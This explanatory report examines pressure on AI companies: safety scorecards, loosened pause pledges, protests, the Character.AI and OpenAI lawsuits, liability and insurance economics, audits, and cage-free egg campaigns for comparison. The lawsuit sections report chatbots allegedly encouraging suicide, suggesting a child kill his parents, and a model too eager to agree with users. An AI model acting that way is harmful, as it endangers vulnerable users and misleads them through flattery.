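| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

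The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it, but answering also directly improves a company's score, because one indicator is whether it completed the survey. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could have excellent safety practices and reasonably disagree with that statement.

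Changes in grades between editions are also hard to interpret because the indicators change. The institute kept 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two to the current harms domain, on serious incidents and military use. xAI failed that domain, partly because users of its Grok chatbot had mass-produced sexual images of real people, including minors. The company's overall grade might have been higher without the new indicators, but it would be hard to defend leaving out an incident like that.

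### How weights change a ranking

The index weights its six domains equally, but different weights can reverse the order of two companies. Under equal weights, Alibaba Cloud finished ahead of xAI. The table below converts their published grades to numbers on the index's own scale. The conversion is slightly inaccurate because letter grades leave out the decimals in the underlying scores.

| Domain | Alibaba Cloud | xAI |
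|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F (0) | D- (0.7) |
| Safety frameworks | D- (0.7) | D (1.0) |
| Current harms | C- (1.7) | F (0) |
| Existential safety | F (0) | F (0) |
| Governance and accountability | D- (0.7) | F (0) |
| Information sharing | D (1.0) | D (1.0) |
| **Equal weights** | **4.1 / 6 = 0.68** | **2.7 / 6 = 0.45** |
| **First two domains count three times** | **5.5 / 10 = 0.55** | **6.1 / 10 = 0.61** |

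Someone who worries mainly about future catastrophes could reasonably give extra weight to risk assessment and safety frameworks, and so rank xAI higher. Someone who worries about harm to people today could just as reasonably put Alibaba Cloud even further ahead.

The top of the ranking is much more stable. Anthropic led five of the six domains and came close behind OpenAI in risk assessment, so OpenAI could overtake it only if that domain made up nearly all of the overall score. The large gaps between groups of companies are therefore more informative than whether a company finished sixth or seventh.

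### Did low grades change anything?

The index has received plenty of press coverage. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, compared the winter edition to a report card that technology companies wouldn't want to stick on the fridge. There is much less evidence that the grades have changed what companies do.

Whistleblowing policies are one possible case. In summer 2025 the institute noted that only OpenAI had published its policy in full, and urged others to follow. By June 2026 Anthropic had published one too. But another group had also been campaigning for publication, and California's new law had made companies review how they handle employees' concerns. Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth is another possible case. It published a more detailed safety framework and answered the survey, but it had also changed its AI leadership and faced new legal deadlines in Europe and the United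 States.

The four lowest-ranked companies have responded least. None of them answered the latest survey, though xAI had done so for earlier editions. Reputational pressure works best on a company that has promised to be safe and has customers or recruits who care about safety, so it may have the least effect on the companies with the worst practices.

### Loosening the promises

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the voluntary system as eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

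Anthropic's change attracted the most criticism because its promise had been the strongest. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Under version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic commits only to considering a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. The new version also makes Anthropic more open about its risks by providing for outside reviews of its risk reports.

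OpenAI's policy similarly allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. These conditions are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. That promise included no exception for what competitors do.

Anthropic can reasonably argue that publicly revising a promise is more honest than leaving in place one it no longer means to keep, and Kaplan may be right that it is futile for one company to pause alone. But people want a promise to pause mainly for the time when pausing would hurt the company, and the promise gives them little protection if the company can withdraw it then.

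The revision also shows how small the reputational penalty can be. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel still gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework. That was the best grade in the domain, because the other companies' frameworks were weaker, and journalists could accurately report that Anthropic had come first again.

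### Safetywashing and paperwork

Safetywashing is easy when nobody agrees on what counts as progress on safety. One of the index's reviewers warned that companies may present their product as safer than the alternatives when it differs only marginally on the largest risks.

Benchmarks can mislead in the same way. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores for general ability, and found that the two were highly correlated on many of the safety benchmarks. A company could train a larger model, which would score higher for truthfulness because it knew more facts, and announce an advance in safety. The index uses several benchmarks in its current harms domain, although its reviewers treated good scores as a minimum.

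Grades based on disclosure can also reward what a company publishes over what it does. Suppose Northgate AI, the invented company, publishes a 40-page safety framework with a risk committee, four danger levels and an annual review, but its managers ignore the framework whenever a release is late. A competitor has published only two pages, but its head of safety can stop any release and did so twice last year without announcing it. A reviewer who can see only public documents will give Northgate the better grade. The competitor's cheapest way to improve its own grade would be to hire someone to write a longer framework.

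The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Disclosure still has some value because employees can quote a written commitment and outsiders can check whether the company kept it, as the Gemini case shows. Auditors who inspect a company's own records could get a more accurate picture of what it does.

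Scorecards can also test models directly instead of relying on company documents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker launched in December that scores how models behave as autonomous agents. It found large differences, with downloadable models doing worst. A company can't improve such a score by writing a policy, though it can train its model to do well on the tests the tracker uses. The score also gives little information about how the company would handle a model it hadn't released.

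### Hunger strikes and marches

Few people have joined street protests over AI risk so far. PauseAI organises protests and lobbying and forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI's members have gone further and blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

In 2025 a few activists in the San Francisco area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligent AI. Michaël Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office for a week, told Transformer for its article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a one-day protest doesn't put pressure on a company and that he wanted to be harder to ignore. He asked DeepMind to state publicly that it would stop developing frontier models if the other major companies did.

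Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in, which is close to what Trazzi had wanted. There is no sign that the hunger strike changed Hassabis's mind, though, and his statement did not commit DeepMind to anything while its rivals kept going.

Trazzi then organised a march in San Francisco in March 2026, which began outside Anthropic's office. The marchers made the same demand of the companies' chief executives. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. A company can easily ignore a protest of that size if it loses no sales or staff.

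Activists disagree about how to attract more people. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that protests will grow only if they take up jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centres, which worry far more people than extinction does. The writer Anton Leicht fears that a movement built on those concerns would drop catastrophic risk when negotiating a law. Both could be right, since a broad coalition might win more power over AI companies but use it mostly for other purposes, much as shareholders have filed proposals about water and climate.

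### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Researchers call the more confrontational part of a movement its radical flank. It might help moderate groups by drawing attention to the cause and making their demands look reasonable, or it might harm them by making the whole movement look extreme.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg gave people descriptions of invented animal rights and climate groups and varied how radical one of the groups was. When that group used radical tactics, support for the moderate group rose, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics didn't have this effect. The experiments isolate the cause well, but reading about an invented group is very different from being delayed by a real protest.

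For *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, though other news that week could have influenced them too. The research organisation Social Change Lab reached a similar conclusion about Insulate Britain, whose road blockades were unpopular and, by the group's own account, failed. According to Transformer, the lab credits the blockades with bringing attention to home insulation, which helped moderate groups win policy changes.

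These results may apply less well to AI. Friends of the Earth was already famous, so people who disliked the blockades had a familiar alternative to support. Most people couldn't name a moderate AI safety group, and may judge the whole cause by the first protester they see on the news.

The evidence on violence is less favourable. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) studied mass non-violent campaigns around the world, mostly against governments. Where armed groups were fighting for the same cause, they did not improve the campaigns' chances of success overall, and they tended to reduce the number of people taking part. Parents who might bring their children to a peaceful march will stay at home if they expect a fight.

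AI campaigners have already had to deal with this problem. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of an alleged threat from an activist linked to Stop AI. Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a document listing other AI executives' home addresses. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years.

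PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned violence after the threat, and PauseAI "unequivocally" condemned the April attack. Some people on social media celebrated the attack, which could make the damage worse, because an executive who sees strangers applauding an attack on a colleague's home has less reason to meet peaceful critics. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people a better outlet than violence, noting that decades of climate campaigning have led to few attacks on oil executives. That is somewhat reassuring about mass movements, but while PauseAI can expel members who break its rules, it can't control what a stranger on its chat server does.

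## Lawsuits, insurance and audits: Character.AI and the price of harm

A low grade or a protest hurts an AI company only if customers, staff or investors respond by withholding their money or work, whereas a court can order the company to pay the people it harmed. In 2024, families of young people who had died or been harmed began suing Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented or famous characters.

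### The first wrongful-death suit

Former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021, and investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In August 2024 Google hired both founders back and reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence to the company's technology. Much of the money went to shareholders, so the company no longer had it when the lawsuits came.

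Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy, began using Character.AI in April 2023, shortly after he turned 14. His mental health soon declined severely, according to the complaint described in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. He died by suicide in February 2024, minutes after exchanging messages with one of the app's chatbots. In October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that they had designed the app to pass itself off as a real person, and even a lover.

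The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in the Middle District of Florida, refused to dismiss the suit on that ground (Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025). According to the Free Speech Center, she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", but she accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive it. She did dismiss a claim that the defendants had intentionally caused emotional distress.

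Her most important finding was that the app counted as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. Garcia could therefore argue her case like someone suing over faulty brakes, who has to prove that the brakes were defective and caused the crash, but not that the manufacturer wanted anyone to get hurt. She could also keep suing Google, which had far more money than Character.AI.

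No jury heard the case. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the court documents did not disclose the terms. Because of the settlement, Conway's ruling remains a trial judge's preliminary decision, which other courts don't have to follow. Other AI companies also can't tell what a similar death would cost them, because the terms are secret.

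### What prompted each change

Character.AI made its app safer in several steps after Garcia sued, but it was under pressure from regulators and journalists as well as from families.

| When | Change | What had just happened | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Limits on sexual chats with minors; messages pointing users to help | Garcia sued the same day | The suit, or the death itself |
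| December 2024 | A more cautious model for teenagers | Two Texas families sued, and the state's attorney general opened an investigation | Unclear |
| October 2025 | Removal of several bots, including one modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein | Journalists found them | Publicity |
| November 2025 | No open-ended chats for under-18s; age checks | More suits, a federal inquiry and a Senate bill | Regulators, helped by the suits |

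Character.AI made its first change on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The company could not have redesigned its app in a day, so it must have started earlier. It may have known the suit was coming, or the boy's death alone may have prompted it to act.

The ban on open-ended chats was the largest change. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company attributed the ban at least partly to inquiries from regulators. Crediting the lawsuits might have encouraged more of them, so the company had a reason to prefer this explanation, but the dates support it. Garcia's suit had been running for a year, while the Federal Trade Commission had begun questioning seven chatbot companies only in September, and two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors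 the day before the announcement.

The suits probably helped prompt regulators to investigate. Texas opened its investigation about seven weeks after Garcia sued, in the same week that the two Texas families sued. The families alleged that a chatbot had told one child to harm himself and had suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. Allegations like these give an attorney general both a lead and a political reason to pursue it.

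It is harder to tell how much safer teenagers became. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told Nolan that the ban was a "good first step", but that the company had not explained how it would check ages or considered how suddenly losing a chatbot might affect a child who depended on it. The features that made people dependent also remained in place for adults. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports similar doubts. Teenagers shut out of Character.AI could switch to another companion app, so the number who left overstates the number who became safer.

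### Bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI's legal trouble continued after it settled with the families. On 8 January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* notes that Pennsylvania sued in May over chatbots that had posed as licensed professionals. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October.

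Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The high costs alone would probably have bankrupted it. From January to August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Even at that peak, it would have lost about $4.2 million a month before legal costs. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without the legal problems.

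The lawsuits may still have hastened the end. The company lost part of its audience when it barred minors, and investors who might have covered the losses of a fast-growing app had good reason to avoid one that several states were investigating or suing.

In December a firm called Smirks and Pangs won the app at auction with a bid of just over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to Character.AI's statement *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, as The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. Together the bids are about a twentieth of what investors thought the company was worth in 2023. The court still has to approve both deals,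 at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

State attorneys general used the bankruptcy to press for safety again. Two days after the filing, they told the court that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft sale contract left out all nine of their conditions. The company has since announced that the buyer won't receive the accounts or data of users under 18, which may be a concession to the states.

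The app will probably keep running after the company that the families sued is gone. Bankruptcy courts often let a buyer take over a business free of old claims, and people with unsettled claims then share what is left with the other creditors. Character.AI listed assets of $50 million to $100 million, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), and more than 200 parties may have a claim on them or an interest in the case.

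### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI can pay far more in damages than Character.AI can, and many more people use its chatbot. Relatives of people who died have brought several suits against OpenAI since August 2025.

| Suit | Deaths | Main allegation | Change that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine family, August 2025 | Adam Raine, aged 16, by suicide | ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family | Parental controls in September 2025, and later a system that estimates users' ages |
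| Seven suits, November 2025 | Four people aged 17 to 48, by suicide; three other plaintiffs alleged psychological harm | OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o, a model too eager to agree with its users | OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 |
| Estate of Suzanne Adams, December 2025 | Adams, aged 83, killed by her son, who then killed himself | ChatGPT reinforced the son's paranoid delusions about her | The same withdrawal |

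Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has denied that its products were responsible for Adam Raine's death. OpenAI promised parental controls on the day his parents sued, more than two weeks before the Federal Trade Commission began its inquiry. The suit and its publicity therefore explain the promise better than the federal inquiry does, although 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about children's safety the day before the suit. Character.AI, by contrast, made its strictest change after regulators had acted.

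The withdrawal of GPT-4o is weaker evidence that the lawsuits had an effect. OpenAI had already tried to retire the model in August 2025 and brought it back because users complained. When it withdrew the model again, it explained that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. The lawsuits may have made OpenAI less willing to give in to complaints a second time.

In October 2025 OpenAI also reported that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations that showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. By OpenAI's own measurement, an updated model gave unsatisfactory answers in mental health conversations 65 to 80 per cent less often. That result is closer to evidence of lower risk than a promise or a new setting, but it measures the quality of answers, not how many people were harmed.

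The Adams case differs from the others because the woman who died was not the one using the chatbot. She had no ChatGPT subscription to cancel and no agreement with OpenAI. A lawsuit is one of the few ways someone in her position, or her family, can make an AI company pay for harm to people who aren't its customers.

### How firms respond when accidents cost them money

Tsoy's model of travel agencies that buy access to a chatbot shows how damages could affect spending on safety. In the model's cost formula, higher damages would raise b, the cost of the errors that remain after training.

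An agency's profit is its sales, less its production costs, the cost of accidents, the access fee and its own safety training. The provider's profit is the fees it collects, less the cost of running the model and of its own safety training. The two kinds of training combine as

N = k + (n + 1)^ρ

where k is the number of training examples the agency adds, n is the number the provider adds, and ρ reflects how useful the provider's general examples are for the agency's particular work. If ρ is one half, 9,999 examples from the provider are worth only 100 of the agency's own.

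An example with two agencies shows how competition raises their spending. The amount each sells per customer, q, and its profit before paying for safety training are

q = (2 − γ − 2c + γc′) / (4 − γ²)

profit = M × q²

where c is the agency's own cost per unit, c′ is its rival's, M is the number of customers, and γ runs from 0 for unrelated services to 1 for identical ones. Suppose there are 100 million customers, γ is 0.8, and each agency's cost is 50 cents. Safety training would cost an agency $1 million and cut its cost to 45 cents by preventing accidents. After paying for any training, their profits are:

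| Who pays for training | Agency A | Agency B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $3.19m | $3.19m | $6.38m |
| Only A | $3.34m | $2.78m | $6.12m |
| Both | $2.86m | $2.86m | $5.72m |

If B doesn't train, A does better by training. B then does better by training too, making $2.86 million instead of $2.78 million. Both train, although they would make more money if neither did. The game has the same structure as the race between frontier companies, but here rivalry leads to more safety because an accident immediately costs the agency money. A frontier company that rushes a release may leave most of the harm to others.

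More of this gain comes at the rival's expense when the agencies' services are more similar. When γ is 0.8, training raises A's profit by $1.15 million before training costs, and B loses $0.41 million. When γ is 0.2, A gains about as much but B loses only $0.11 million, so A's interest is nearly the same as the industry's.

The model leaves out several things that matter in the Character.AI case. In the main version, only the agencies pay for accidents, although Tsoy finds similar results when the provider is also liable. The model assumes that extra safety data never makes the chatbot less useful, so it has no equivalent of barring a large group of customers. It also excludes catastrophes, where the company's losses can be very different from the harm to everyone else.

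### Why liability fails for very large harms

Suppose an AI company could spend $20 million a year on safety work that cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The expected saving to society is

(0.01 − 0.005) × $10 billion = $50 million

so the work is clearly worth doing. But if the whole company is worth $1 billion, it can't lose more than that, however much a court awards. Its own expected saving is

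(0.01 − 0.005) × $1 billion = $5 million

and it doesn't spend the $20 million. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Stricter judges or better lawyers wouldn't help, because the company already expects to lose everything if the harm occurs. Character.AI reached a similar position at a much smaller scale, since a few large verdicts could have exceeded all its assets.

Large harms may also be harder to trace to anyone. Setzer's messages showed which chatbot he had been talking to. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy huge amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, the user only made a lawful request, and the developer can argue that it sold a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to examine how the system worked, including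 its goals and safeguards, as evidence about the people who built and deployed it. That could help a court assign blame, but it would not enable a bankrupt company to pay damages.

The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), argues against strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it wasn't at fault. He worries that courts see the person an AI system harmed but not the many it helped, so they may discourage systems that do more good than harm. This is a serious objection for everyday products. A chatbot might talk many people out of suicide, but its maker would be sued only over the deaths. The objection is weaker in the $20 million example, where the company can keep selling its product and only has to make it safer.

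Another law professor, Gabriel Weil, has proposed making companies pay in advance for disasters that would bankrupt them. If an AI system caused a small harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the company took. A company worth $1 billion can pay $50 million after a near miss but not $10 billion after a disaster. The proposal depends on near misses happening first and on juries estimating how bad they could have been.

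### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead require the company to insure itself against the full $10 billion. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs and profit, the yearly premium would be

without the safety work: 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

with the safety work: 0.005 × $10 billion = $50 million

Spending $20 million would now save the company $50 million, so it would do the work. Insurance succeeds here, unlike the threat of a lawsuit, because the company has to pay the premium every year while it is still solvent.

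The company would do the work for any discount above $20 million, so the insurer could price in less than half of the real improvement and the company would still act. Partial cover could also be enough. The work cuts the chance of a claim from 1% to 0.5%, which reduces expected claims by $20 million on $4 billion of cover, so any compulsory cover above $4 billion would make the work worthwhile.

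But if the insurer can't tell whether the company has done the safety work, it will charge $100 million either way, and the company will keep its $20 million. The insurer must also estimate how likely the harm is, how large it could be and how much the safety work helps. Car insurers get such figures from millions of past crashes, but an insurer of AI catastrophes would have no past claims to study. Even for smaller harms, insurers can't see what the harm cost when settlements are secret, as Character.AI's are.

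The insurer must also know how many clients could claim at once. If ten companies build on the same model, one flaw could affect them all on the same day, and an insurer that had planned for one $10 billion claim would face ten. If it held only $2 billion in reserves, it would be judgment-proof too, and might set its premiums too low because it would never pay the full claim. A government that made insurance compulsory would therefore have to supervise the insurers' reserves.

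Nuclear power in the United States provides a partial precedent. Each plant must carry about $500 million of private insurance, and after a serious accident all the operators would contribute to a shared pool that raises the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators have a reason to watch one another's safety because each would help pay for another's accident. But the law caps their liability at that total, so the scheme doesn't fully cover the worst possible accident.

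### What insurers will cover

Many ordinary business insurance policies don't mention AI, so it is unclear whether they cover its mistakes. In late 2025, insurers including AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The same month, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, urged governments to quickly approve or reject the insurers' requests.

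An exclusion leaves victims more dependent on what the company can pay. It can also improve incentives, because a company that knows it has no cover must either take more care or buy a special policy, whose seller may ask about safety.

Specialist insurers have begun to offer such policies. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. It assesses the tool first to set a baseline for later performance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, ties its insurance for AI agents to a standard called AIUC-1, which requires clients to pass independent tests for problems such as data leaks and harmful output. These policies suit the kind of accident in Tsoy's model, such as a chatbot that misinforms customers about refunds.

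Current insurance cover is far too small for a catastrophe. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, which is 3 per cent of the harm in the example. Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, so a government probably could not order frontier companies to buy full cover. It could require them to buy as much as the market can supply and to share losses above that among themselves, as nuclear operators do. Alternatively, the state could act as insurer of last resort and charge each company a premium based on its safety.

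### Audits as evidence for insurers and buyers

Insurers and customers need someone to check an AI company's safety claims. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to do this with access to confidential information, much as accountants examine a company's books. The auditors would cover misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction and self-harm. They would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

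Not every audit justifies the same confidence, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice; recommended as a minimum for all frontier companies |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | Recommended soon for the most advanced companies |
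| AAL-3 | A fuller picture of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving them about anything important | Not yet feasible |

OpenAI's promise of access for outside evaluators is a step from the first level towards the second.

The audit level matters a great deal for insurance. Suppose Northgate AI, the invented company, claims to have done the $20 million of safety work and asks for the $50 million discount. At AAL-1, auditors might confirm that the model on sale has good safeguards but take Northgate's word that it also protects a more powerful internal prototype. If Northgate is lying, it gets part of the discount without paying for the work. At AAL-2, auditors could interview staff and examine internal records, which would make the lie much harder to sustain. Even an AAL-4 audit would establish only that Northgate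 had done the work, and the insurer would still have to estimate how much the work reduced the chance of a disaster.

Buyers can use audits more easily, because they can refuse a system whose developer lacks an AAL-2 audit without putting a price on the risk. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audits into their purchasing rules, especially for health and defence, and require frontier companies to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes defence an unpromising place to start.

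Auditors may go easy on the companies that pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to risky mortgage securities issued by the banks that paid their fees. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, rules against shopping for a lenient auditor, and an official body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several contributors work for organisations that would carry out the audits or sell the insurance, so they have an interest in the plan, but these safeguards would restrict their organisations too. An insurer could also choose the auditor, and it would have good reason to prefer a strict one if it might have to pay billions after a disaster.

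Audits also go out of date quickly, because a company can change its model within days of an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want findings to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change. An insurer could write the same condition into its policy, ending cover if Northgate released a model the auditors hadn't approved. If insurance were compulsory, Northgate could not legally release the model without the auditors' approval, and its biologists would have the veto that the pension funds did not request.

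## A campaign with measured results: cage-free eggs

Most pressure on AI companies is too recent, and aimed at too few companies, to show how often it works. Animal welfare groups have a much longer record with food companies, and AI campaigners often cite it as a model. *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025) reports that these groups, with fewer than a thousand full-time advocates worldwide, have persuaded more than 2,700 companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. A battery cage gives each hen about as much floor space as a sheet of letter paper.

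### How a campaign runs

Campaigners usually choose a large buyer of eggs, such as a supermarket or hotel chain, rather than a farm, because the buyer has a brand to protect and its decision affects orders from many farms. They first ask the company privately to buy only cage-free eggs by a stated year, most often 2025. A Humane League employee, commenting on *Cage free in the US*, explained that the group goes public only if talks stall. If the company publishes its progress, the group sometimes agrees to take down its campaign material, which makes past campaigns hard for researchers to find.

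Campaigners track pledges and may have to campaign again if a company delays. In 2016, Ahold and Delhaize, two supermarket groups that later merged, promised to be cage-free by 2022 and 2025 respectively. In December 2024, the merged company postponed its deadline by seven years. Activists demonstrated and delivered thousands of petition signatures to the headquarters of Hannaford, one of the company's American chains, according to Mercy For Animals' *Your Persistence Forced a Retail Giant to Step Up for Hens*.

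In March 2026 Ahold Delhaize agreed to publish annual figures and set a target for every second year. Humane World Action Fund (2026) gives the first two targets as 75 per cent cage-free in 2026 and 85 per cent in 2028, and estimates that the full commitment will affect more than 5 million hens a year. The campaign made the promise much easier to check, but it did not reverse the seven-year delay, and the final deadline is still 2032.

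### Pledges made and kept

The most quoted figure comes from the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal groups. In August 2025 it reported that companies had fulfilled 92 per cent of the pledges due by the end of 2024, up from 89 per cent a year earlier. According to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*, the count covered 1,147 companies, so about 1,055 had fulfilled theirs.

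That figure excludes pledges due in 2025, which Bollard and Buckland say was the deadline most big food companies chose. Walmart, Kroger and Target had backed away from their pledges by June 2025. Food manufacturers did better. The Humane League's *Here Are the Food Manufacturers That Kept Their Word to Animals* (2026) found that most had met the deadline, including Campbell's and Hershey, though others had removed their pledges or stopped reporting.

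The 92 per cent is also a share of companies rather than hens, as a commenter on *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* (2025) objected. Suppose nine bakeries that each need 10,000 hens keep their pledges, and a supermarket that needs 5 million doesn't. The fulfilment rate is 90 per cent, but fewer than 2 per cent of the hens are out of cages.

Companies can also narrow a pledge, or meet it with credits by paying for extra cage-free eggs in one place to offset caged eggs in another. The Open Wing Alliance praised Unilever in its August 2025 report, but Unilever has since announced that it will drop its goal of going fully cage-free worldwide, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *Asia Left Behind* (2026). Unilever reports that its eggs are 100 per cent cage-free in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania is 7 per cent. The hotel group IHG reports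 that 99.2 per cent of its American hotels meet its commitment, but none in Greater China do.

Government data on hens are a better test, because the campaigners don't collect them. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) estimated that the country had 148.8 million cage-free hens at the start of July. That was about 48 per cent of the roughly 312 million hens laying eggs for eating (USDA, *Chickens and Eggs*, 2026), up from 13 per cent in 2017. Bollard and Buckland put the share at 62 per cent in Europe and 82 per cent in Britain in mid-2025.

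WATTAgNet's *US cage-free egg pledges coming due, chaos not expected* reports a USDA estimate that about two-thirds of American hens would need to be cage-free from 2025 if companies honoured every pledge and states enforced their laws. The rise from 13 to 48 per cent is about 65 per cent of the increase needed. That is a large change in under ten years, but 65 per cent is well below 92 per cent.

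### How much the pledges caused

State laws account for much of the American rise. Informa Markets' *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production* reports a USDA estimate that bans on selling caged eggs would affect nearly 25 per cent of the US population by 2026. If people in those states eat as many eggs per person as other Americans, the bans require about 25 of the 48 percentage points.

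Organic eggs must also be cage-free, and people would probably have bought most of them without any pledge. USDA counts 21.9 million organic hens, or 7 per cent of the flock. If three-quarters of their eggs go to states without a ban, they account for another 5 points:

48 − 25 − 5 = 18 points

That leaves about 56 million hens attributable to the pledges and all other causes. The estimate is rough. Arizona has postponed its ban by seven years, so the laws may require slightly less than 25 points. The campaigns may also have helped pass the laws, since many of the same groups supported both and a supermarket that is already changing its suppliers has less reason to oppose a ban.

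Prices probably explain less of the shift to cage-free eggs. Bird flu has reduced the supply of caged eggs more than the supply of cage-free eggs, and an issue of USDA's *Egg Markets Overview* records cage-free eggs advertised for less than caged ones. A temporary discount might attract shoppers, but it doesn't explain why farmers spent years building cage-free barns.

Shoppers were not following the pledges closely either. Caputo (2023) found that 56 per cent of consumers didn't know whether their grocery store had made a cage-free pledge. Companies that kept their pledges seem to have done so more to avoid bad publicity than to please customers.

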